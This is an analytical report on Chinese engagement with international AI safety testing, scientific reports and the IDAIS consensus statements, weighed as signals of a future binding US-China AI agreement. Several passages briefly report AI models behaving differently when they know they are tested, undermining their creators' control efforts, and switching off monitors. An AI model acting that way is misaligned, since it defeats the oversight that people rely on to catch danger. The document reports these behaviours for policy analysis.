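# Chinese engagement with international AI safety testing as a signal for forecasts of a binding AI agreement

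## What counts as Chinese engagement, and what might it predict?

Since 2023, Chinese scientists, companies and officials have taken part in a growing range of international work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have attended the global AI safety summits, advised on international scientific reports and signed joint statements with Western colleagues. In 2025 China gained a counterpart to other countries' national institutes for testing AI models, and in 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The two countries lead the field but have no agreement that legally limits what either may build. For forecasters looking for early signs of one, Chinese participation in safety testing is an obvious candidate. Its value as a sign depends on the kind of participation and on exactly what is being forecast.

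### Evaluations and the bodies that run them

Evaluation, or testing, means measuring what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, before or after its release. To test whether a model can help people break into computer networks, for example, evaluators build practice networks with known weaknesses, give the model the software a human intruder would use and record how far it gets over many attempts. They can then compare the result with what human specialists or earlier models achieve. To test behaviour, they might give the model a goal that it can reach only by breaking a rule, and watch what it does. To test safeguards, they pose as malicious users and try to get the model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

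Test results depend heavily on the evaluators' methods. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better tools or more time, so a low score can understate what it is able to do. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators therefore ask for more than chat access, including a version of the model without safeguards, records of its intermediate reasoning, and several weeks to test it before release. Companies guard such access closely. Governments also have reason to keep some tests secret, because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains a fair amount of sensitive knowledge itself.

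An AI safety institute is a national body, usually created by the government, that evaluates advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the institutes' core functions as technical research and evaluations, developing standards, and international cooperation. The early institutes were not regulators, so they could not block a model's release, and they relied on companies to give them access.

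### Who is talking to whom

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. In track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. On 20 September 2026, for example, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led delegations to trade talks in New York, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams also discussed AI. Track 2 talks include only private experts, as in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, which lets a government hear and suggest ideas without officially endorsing them.

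The labels are harder to apply to China than to the United States. Many of the Chinese experts in these meetings work at institutions that answer to the state. According to DigiChina, all eight founding members of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes are subject to state supervision, and some sit under government ministries. A professor from such an institution may well report back to officials after a track 2 meeting, but the professor's signature on a joint statement does not make it the Chinese government's position.

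### The outcome to forecast

A binding agreement here means an accord, whatever its name, that places legal obligations concerning advanced AI on both the United States and China. It need not cover every country or every risk. A treaty that the US Senate approves or an executive agreement that a president concludes without the Senate would count, because either can bind the United States under international law. Signing a treaty that still needs ratification would not be enough.

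Several weaker outcomes are easy to confuse with a binding agreement in a headline. In a political declaration, governments state a shared view without taking on a legal duty. China signed one at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. The most recent example comes from the meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards called it a major achievement that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions, whereas a legal text would have required both sides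 to agree on one wording.

A technical arrangement is narrower and more practical: officials or institutes settle how they will do some particular thing together. After the Trump–Xi summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel may prove useful in a crisis. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use, or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

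A treaty can also have full legal force but leave out the United States or China. European states and a group of other countries that did not include China drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in September 2024. The convention would not count as a binding agreement in the sense used here unless both the United States and China joined.

The distinction matters because the weaker outcomes may be all that the two governments want. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Sacks thought it would be enough for the leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would create political space for further work. A forecaster who counts such an acknowledgement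 as a step towards a treaty is assuming that weaker outcomes lead to binding ones, which is the point in question.

### Seven degrees of engagement

Chinese engagement with testing can mean anything from a professor attending a conference to foreign inspectors working inside a Chinese laboratory. It helps to divide that range into seven degrees.

1. Individuals take part in a personal capacity. Some Chinese experts joined sessions of a US-hosted meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, although China was not a member.
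2. The state nominates experts. Beijing might choose a scientist to sit on the advisory panel of an international report.
3. An organisation represents China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025, describes itself as doing so.
4. Officials exchange testing methods. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected this to happen.
5. Both sides test the same models, jointly or in parallel. Institutes in Beijing and Washington might run one set of tests on a model that anyone can download, then compare scores.
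6. Each side accepts the other's results as valid, which is called mutual recognition. A Chinese regulator might clear an American model on the strength of an American test report, and the reverse.
7. One side's evaluators get access to the other's unreleased models. An American team might spend two weeks with a Chinese company's next model before the public sees it.

Degrees 1 to 3 differ in who speaks for China, while degrees 4 and above differ in how much each side discloses or accepts on trust. Sharing general advice on how to design a test carries little risk. Showing a rival an unreleased model exposes commercial secrets and perhaps military ones, and relying on a rival's test report means letting its evaluators judge a danger to one's own citizens.

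The scale is rough. Countries could skip a degree if, for example, two institutes tested the same downloadable model without first officially exchanging methods. The Chinese delegation at Bletchley doesn't fit neatly into one degree, since it was a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. Companies don't fit well either. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments, which probably belongs near degree 1 because the company promised nothing on behalf of the state. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That puts degree 4 on the agenda, but the two countries would have to actually exchange methods to reach it.

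### When is an event evidence?

An event is evidence of a coming agreement only if it is more likely when an agreement is on its way than when it is not. Forecasters call this comparison a likelihood ratio. A Chinese professor speaking at a safety workshop in Singapore should barely change the forecast, because professors go to such workshops whether relations between the Chinese and American governments are good or bad, and would go whether or not anyone was drafting a treaty. If Beijing let American evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model, the forecast should change a good deal, because a government that never intended to accept limits would have little reason to run that risk, while one preparing to accept them might need to.

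A government that wants to avoid obligations may offer dialogue as a substitute, because talking requires little of it and eases the pressure to commit. If that were Beijing's or Washington's reason for taking part, more contact would be a weak sign that no agreement was coming.

Forecasters may also count the same news several times when events are related. The AI dialogue, the incident channel and the expected exchange of testing methods all came out of one series of meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Someone who has already raised their forecast because the two leaders are on better terms has already accounted for much of the information in those announcements.

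### Why testing might matter to a treaty, and why it might not

Testing deserves more attention than most scientific exchange because a limit on model capabilities requires an agreed way to measure them. If the United States and China agreed never to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, they would have to settle which tasks represent that ability, how hard evaluators must try to draw it out, what score crosses the line and who runs the test. If each side used its own methods, the same model could pass in China and fail in the United States, and each government could suspect the other of choosing an easier test. Evaluators who had already compared methods and found out why their scores differed would have removed an obstacle before negotiations began.

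How much testing helps depends on what the treaty covers. Enforcing a cap on the computing power used for training would require counting chips and monitoring data centres, and model tests would play a small part. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons concerns how armies operate rather than how models perform in tests. Even where tests are essential, they only help governments keep an agreement and don't give either government a reason to want one.

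Technical contact can go on for years without any commitment, and the record since Bletchley is consistent with that. In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on AI safety. A year later, the AI safety institutes held the first meeting of their own network, and China was not among its ten members.

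Each side also has reasons to keep talking that are unrelated to a treaty. DigiChina read the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that China wanted a seat at the table. Bessent described the new dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and Trump, in the month he agreed to the incident channel, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, as The Straits Times reported. Washington kept its chip export controls out of the talks about the channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The September summit then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*).

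Some assessments are more hopeful. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI are promising. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. That may be right, but two governments can have durable stability without any legal duties to each other about AI.

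### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, where Britain and the United States launch the first two AI safety institutes.
- 14 May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit a group of governments commits to building a network of institutes; China attends but does not join the commitment.
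- November 2024: The network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco, without China as a member.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit.
- July 2025: Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS issue a consensus statement in Shanghai.
- December 2025: The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits China, and the two leaders agree to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Beijing confirms in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
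- 20 September 2026: Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York.
- 26 September 2026: Both governments publish the results of the Washington summit, including the incident channel and an AI dialogue due in November.
- 10 November 2026: Bessent says that the United States expects to exchange testing practices with China.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports the next day that they agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

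## What part do Chinese experts play in the international scientific reports?

Chinese scientists contribute to two international reviews of research on advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and focuses on what the most capable models can do and how they might cause harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in August 2025, has a broader scope, covering AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In both, contributors summarize existing studies and do not test models themselves.

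### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific report, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Britain's AI safety institute houses the secretariat and, according to the UK government (2025), will do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

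As chair, Bengio holds most of the power. Under the procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. The writers draft the text from published research, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the senior advisers (prominent researchers), companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and a few international bodies nominate the panel's members, and the chair tries to bring the panel to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and a member who disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

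A government's only real power in this process is to choose a nominee, who can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown.

### The contributors at Chinese institutions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credited 96 experts. Four worked at institutions in mainland China, the same number as at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and one worked in Hong Kong. Together, these five made up about 5 per cent of the total.

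| Name | Institution | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China's nominee on the panel | China's nominee, on the July 2025 list |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI | Writer | Writer |
| Leila Khalatbari | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Writer | None |
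| Zhipu AI | Company | Industry reviewer | None |

Zeng is the only one whom the Chinese government chose. He is a professor, but his profile for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), also lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a board member of China's national committee on AI governance. He warned the UN Security Council of a risk that AI would cause human extinction, in the short term as well as the long term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on such risks, quotes the warning in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

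Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Zhang, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, advise on the report at the invitation of its chair, Bengio. According to Zhang's institute, the two started the IDAIS meetings in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026)). Russell is also a senior adviser to the report. Some of the same people signed the IDAIS consensus statement in Shanghai in July 2025. A forecaster who treats the report and the IDAIS statements as separate signs of Chinese interest is therefore partly counting the same small group twice.

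Ng helps draft the text, and so probably has the most direct influence on it. Ng's employer, Concordia AI, is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance and has close contacts with Western researchers.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, so the four people in mainland China made up slightly less than 4 per cent. (The edition lists the countries on the panel. Zeng's name comes from the July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.) The Hong Kong writer and Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the first edition's industry reviewers, no longer took part. The second edition's reviewers included OpenAI and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, but no company from mainland China. Zhipu may have declined or may not have received an invitation. Either way, the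 second edition had no Chinese reviewer that builds advanced models and could compare the report's account of testing with its own practice.

### The American absence

The more important change between the editions was that the United States was no longer on the panel. Its nominee in January 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and by July 2025 it was Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. In November, an update between editions, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still put the number of countries on the panel at 30. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), put it at 29, without the United States.

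Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why. American researchers and companies still took part. Many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the text. China kept its seat, although it had far fewer people in the project.

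### What a nominee commits a government to

According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel "provided technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition and endorses no particular policy. They add that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report makes no policy recommendations, so there is little in it for a government to endorse.

Panel members have one task beyond the drafting of the report. According to the UK government, they "will share and promote" the findings in their own countries. This task falls to the experts rather than their governments, and nobody checks whether they do it. The Chinese government could dismiss every finding in the report without breaking any promise.

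### Chinese practice in the report, and the report in China

The 2026 edition gives Chinese safety policy some recognition. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Xu (2026) highlighted the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, and the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made through an industry alliance. The framework sorts risks into categories and suggests countermeasures for each stage of a model's life. Both are guidance or promises, not proof of what companies do. Xu also cited the report's findings that China produced 24.2 per cent of the world's notable models in 2024, and that Chinese models had in some cases come within a year of the best closed ones.

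Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. The International AI Safety Report emphasises that nobody can recall the weights once they are out and that users can strip away the safeguards more easily. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have defended the practice partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt such models for defensive work. Xu quoted the report's passage on these drawbacks without objecting. That suggests state media regard the report as respectable even where it is awkward for Chinese industry, though an English-language article from Washington is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing think.

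Chinese academics have also used the report. Within three weeks of its publication, Liu and Yuan (2026) reviewed its main trends and asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition, in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a commentary for an AI governance centre at Fudan University. But scholars can cite the report whether or not their government nominated someone to its panel.

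A better sign of influence would be a Chinese rule or test that officials adopted because of the report, but the timing makes that hard to establish. China's main standards body for AI safety published the first version of the governance framework in 2024, before the report's first full edition. In February 2026, a week after the second edition, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. A week is too short for the report to have prompted that work. More likely, the report and the Chinese efforts were both responses to the same research.

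### The United Nations panel

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. It covers only non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call, and the Secretary-General drew up a list based on merit, with attention to region and gender and "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country may have more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and their findings do not need UN approval.

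The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States forced a vote on its members on 12 February 2026. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and said the UN should keep to core tasks such as peace and security. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Two of the 40 members are nonetheless American.

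Two are Chinese, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Song runs an AI research institute in Shanghai and heads a centre there for a UN-backed alliance on AI in industry. He has also worked on China's national standards for AI in robots and other physical machines. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the e-commerce company's computing arm, and since 2023 has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institution set up by the Zhejiang provincial government. In 2024 he signed a declaration calling for global cooperation on AI safety risks, but AI Safety in China describes both men as focused on applying AI, building capacity and designing institutions. Neither has a profile like that of Zeng, who has warned the Security Council about extinction.

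The Chinese experts' backgrounds match what Beijing wants from the panel. After the vote, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". China has consistently taken this position at the UN, and it has little to do with limits on the most advanced models.

Governments also differ over what "personal capacity" means. Ukraine abstained in the vote and complained that Russia's nominee had close ties to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. A suspicious government could raise a similar point about Wang, whose laboratory owes its existence to a provincial government. The panel's rules could help settle such doubts, but the governments that created it could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The members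 had to work out how to write reports and handle disagreements.

In March 2026 the panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair, alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Their first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. Its central warning, according to a United Nations (2026) press release, is that current safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Most of the report covers broader topics, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, as UN News (2026) reported. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

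Fudan University says all 40 panel members co-authored the preliminary report. Song and Wang are therefore more closely tied to its conclusions than Zeng is to those of the International AI Safety Report, on which he only gave feedback. But they wrote as individuals, and the panel has no power to regulate.

### Does a nomination cost anything?

Yao, Zhang and Ng are at degree 1 on the scale of engagement, because Bengio chose them and they don't answer to Beijing for their part in the report. Zhipu's review of the first edition is also at degree 1. Zeng is at degree 2, because only his government could fill his seat. Song and Wang are at degree 2 if Beijing nominated them and at degree 1 if they answered the open call. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, counts "two nominations" for China on the Secretary-General's list, but the phrase could refer to the Secretary-General's choices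 as easily as to Beijing's. No one in either project represents China in the way an organisation at degree 3 would.

China's nomination of an expert to the International AI Safety Report is weak evidence that Beijing would accept binding limits. A government that nominates an expert takes on no duty, reveals nothing about its country's models and remains free to reject the result. Even leaving a seat empty seems to matter little, since Australia and the Philippines both had members in January 2025 and were both "awaiting nomination" that July. For the second edition, 29 of the 30 invited countries nominated someone, so China was likely to do so whether or not Beijing ever meant to accept such limits.

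The American refusal shows that taking part has a small downside for some governments. An administration that distrusts international bodies may see a risk in endorsing findings that others could use to argue for regulation. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, so it benefits from a seat on a UN panel. Its participation there is therefore an even weaker sign that it is ready to make concessions.

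Events later in 2026 are another reason not to read much into these seats. In February, the United States stayed out of one scientific report and voted against the other panel, but in May Trump agreed with Xi to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. A forecaster who concluded from the February decisions that Washington would not discuss AI with Beijing would have been wrong within about three months. This is a single case, and a dialogue is far from a treaty, but it suggests that governments use different reasoning when deciding about multilateral science and about bilateral talks.

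China's choice of nominee may reveal more than its decision to nominate someone. On the July 2025 list, Britain had its science ministry's chief scientific adviser, France its national AI coordinator and the United States a government lawyer, while China, like India, had a professor. Zeng's nomination shows that Beijing is willing to be associated with someone who holds his views on extinction risk, but his distance from the ministries also makes those views easy to disown. If Beijing replaced him with an official from a ministry that would have to negotiate or enforce a treaty, the nomination would still require little of the government, but it would be a better clue to its intentions.

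## What did the Shanghai consensus of July 2025 say, and who signed it?

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but several of its Chinese contributors have made some through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the fourth of these meetings, in July 2025, 32 people signed a statement that became known as the Shanghai Consensus. They called for compulsory safety tests of advanced models and international agreement on what AI must never do. They signed as individuals, so the statement belongs at degree 1 on the scale of engagement.

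### The dialogues before Shanghai

The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, each of which has local hosts. In 2024 the forum was a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Shanghai hosts were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, headed by Andrew Yao, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The guests include computer scientists, governance scholars, retired officials and a few people from companies.

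Testing has been on the agenda from the start. The first statement, IDAIS (2023), issued near Oxford in October 2023, called for compulsory registration of advanced models, third-party audits and immediate shutdown of unsafe systems. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing in March, proposed banning AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice in September, asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate safety, and fund research on how to check developers' safety claims independently.

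### What the signatories claimed and requested

The Shanghai meeting concentrated on deception, meaning AI systems that mislead the people who build or supervise them. According to IDAIS, the signatories wrote that some of today's systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A model that could switch off a monitoring program would have the capability. If it tended to do so whenever the program got in its way, it would also have the propensity. Earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as lying largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out. (Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.)

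This claim makes testing more urgent but also less reliable, since a deceptive model may behave well only during tests.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Developers should have to show that their models are safe, through evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and monitoring before and after release.
2. Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
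3. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on later additions.

NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a trade article on a Chinese web portal, gives more detail, though it may paraphrase loosely. It lists third-party assessment before deployment, a way to switch a model off at any time, and mandatory risk disclosure. It also mentions a permanent global oversight body and common standards for testing and verification.

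The first request is directly about testing, and the second depends on testing. Neither is specific enough to put into practice. The summaries from IDAIS and Concordia AI don't specify a test, a score that would keep a model off the market, or qualifications for the outside assessor. A Chinese developer could satisfy the request for third-party assessment by hiring a Chinese laboratory, without showing anything to foreigners. Only the second request would require the United States and China to check on each other.

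The Venice statement (text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*) went further on enforcement, suggesting that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

### The signatories

Fifteen of the 32 signatories worked at institutions in China.

| Name | Position in July 2025 | Earlier IDAIS statements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua University colleges and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
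| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua; former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance | Beijing, Venice |
| Xu Wei | Professor and vice dean, Tsinghua | None |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Venice |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | None |
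| Hu Naying | Senior executive at the same CAICT institute | None |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | None |
| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | None |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of Stepfun, an AI start-up | None |
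| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI, an AI security company | Beijing |
| Brian Tse | Founder and chief executive of Concordia AI | None |

Wei and Hu have the closest links to the government, through CAICT, a government-backed think tank that evaluates models, advises on policy and helps write standards. Both also lead groups within the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which Chinese companies made their voluntary safety commitments. Fu Ying has left office but spent decades as a diplomat. In 2019 the government made Xue chair of a national expert committee on AI governance. Yao, Zhang and the other professors have a much looser connection, through their jobs at state universities.

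The best-known foreign signatories were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager also signed. Two signatories had ties to leading American AI companies. Sam Bowman was a researcher at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks advised xAI and ran the Center for AI Safety. Three signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum itself.

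### The missing names

No minister or ministry official from China or the United States signed. The dialogues do not exclude government officials, though. Ong Chen Hui, an executive at Singapore's government agency for digital media, signed in Venice.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not among the signatories, although two of his researchers are. He probably did not object to red lines in principle, since he had proposed some at a conference in 2024. As head of a state-backed laboratory, he may be more careful than his staff about endorsing demands on governments. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel, signed the first three statements but not this one.

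There were also no signatories from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or Zhipu AI, which are among China's largest AI developers. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, had signed the earlier statement in Beijing, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed the one in Venice. No one from OpenAI, Google or Meta signed in Shanghai either.

Even a chief executive's signature may change little inside a company. Two months after its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu joined the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that neither Zhipu nor the other two Chinese companies that made the promise had published one by November 2025. In all, eight of the twenty companies had failed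 to publish one, so the problem was not limited to China.

### Meetings with officials

The organisers timed the dialogue to end just before the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, which opened in Shanghai on 26 July. IDAIS reports that participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom it does not name. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, it reported that officials were enthusiastic about the red lines. Organisers have an interest in describing their meetings as successful, and officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything.

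Two other meetings have a clearer public record. On 24 July, Hinton, Yao and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Chen talked about building a governance framework for AI and steering the technology in a safe direction, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The article does not mention the consensus. Chen also encouraged the experts to collaborate through the conference, so he was promoting Shanghai as well as discussing risk.

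During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Long said that China attached great importance to both the development and the safety of AI, and Hinton said that AI had to stay under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the most serious risks in these meetings, but notes that the official summaries do not show which risks came up.

### Echoes in Chinese policy

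On 26 July, the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Concordia AI, it proposed shared platforms for safety tests whose results different countries would recognise, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The plan overlaps considerably with the scientists' requests, but officials could hardly have written it in response to a statement about a day old. It names no government body to carry it out. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety measures includes neither red lines nor compulsory third-party assessment.

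CAICT led the launch of an updated set of voluntary company commitments the same day. Signatories promised to join international dialogues on safety and to exchange practices for assessing risks. The new version mentions risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, and omits the earlier version's references to AI agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round.

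Some of the overlap predates any influence the dialogues could have had. MIRI quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China backed discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The international body the scientists asked for in 2025 was therefore close to existing Chinese policy, although the ministry's version did not include checks on red lines.

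Xi Jinping echoed the consensus a year later, when he spoke of the risk of losing control of AI at the July 2026 World AI Conference. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known public mention of that danger as one specific to the technology. The contributors doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power in a society full of AI. A government could pursue that goal through rules on employment or education without testing models for deception.

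Chinese institutions have also accepted IDAIS as respectable. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, cites it as a source of scientific consensus in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai presented the July 2025 consensus as the first global call to keep AI under human control, overlooking IDAIS's earlier statements.

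### The London statement of April 2026

IDAIS met for the fifth time on 17–19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London. Yao and Zhang signed again, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This time the signatories focused on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They warned that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states.

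Their requests on testing were more precise than those from Shanghai. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability above which a model would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted this rule "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the full text from Tsinghua AIR. The signatories thought delays were especially important for models with downloadable weights. For biological risks, they proposed giving the relevant authorities early access to potentially dangerous models.

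They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. However, they recommended that each leading country build its own capacity to test models, which either government could do without a treaty.

Trump and Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue less than a month after the London meeting. The scientists may have helped, but others were also arguing for one. In late April, three American researchers held unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control and found a basis for structured dialogue, as they report in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. By then AI was already going onto the summit's agenda.

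### Did Beijing approve, or did the organisers choose people who agreed?

A hopeful forecaster might read the Shanghai statement as a list of ideas that Beijing tolerates and may later adopt. There is good evidence that Beijing tolerates them. A state-backed laboratory co-hosted the meeting, employees of a government think tank signed the statement, and a Politburo member received two of the participants. People in those positions probably wouldn't sign a public call for international red lines if they expected it to anger their superiors.

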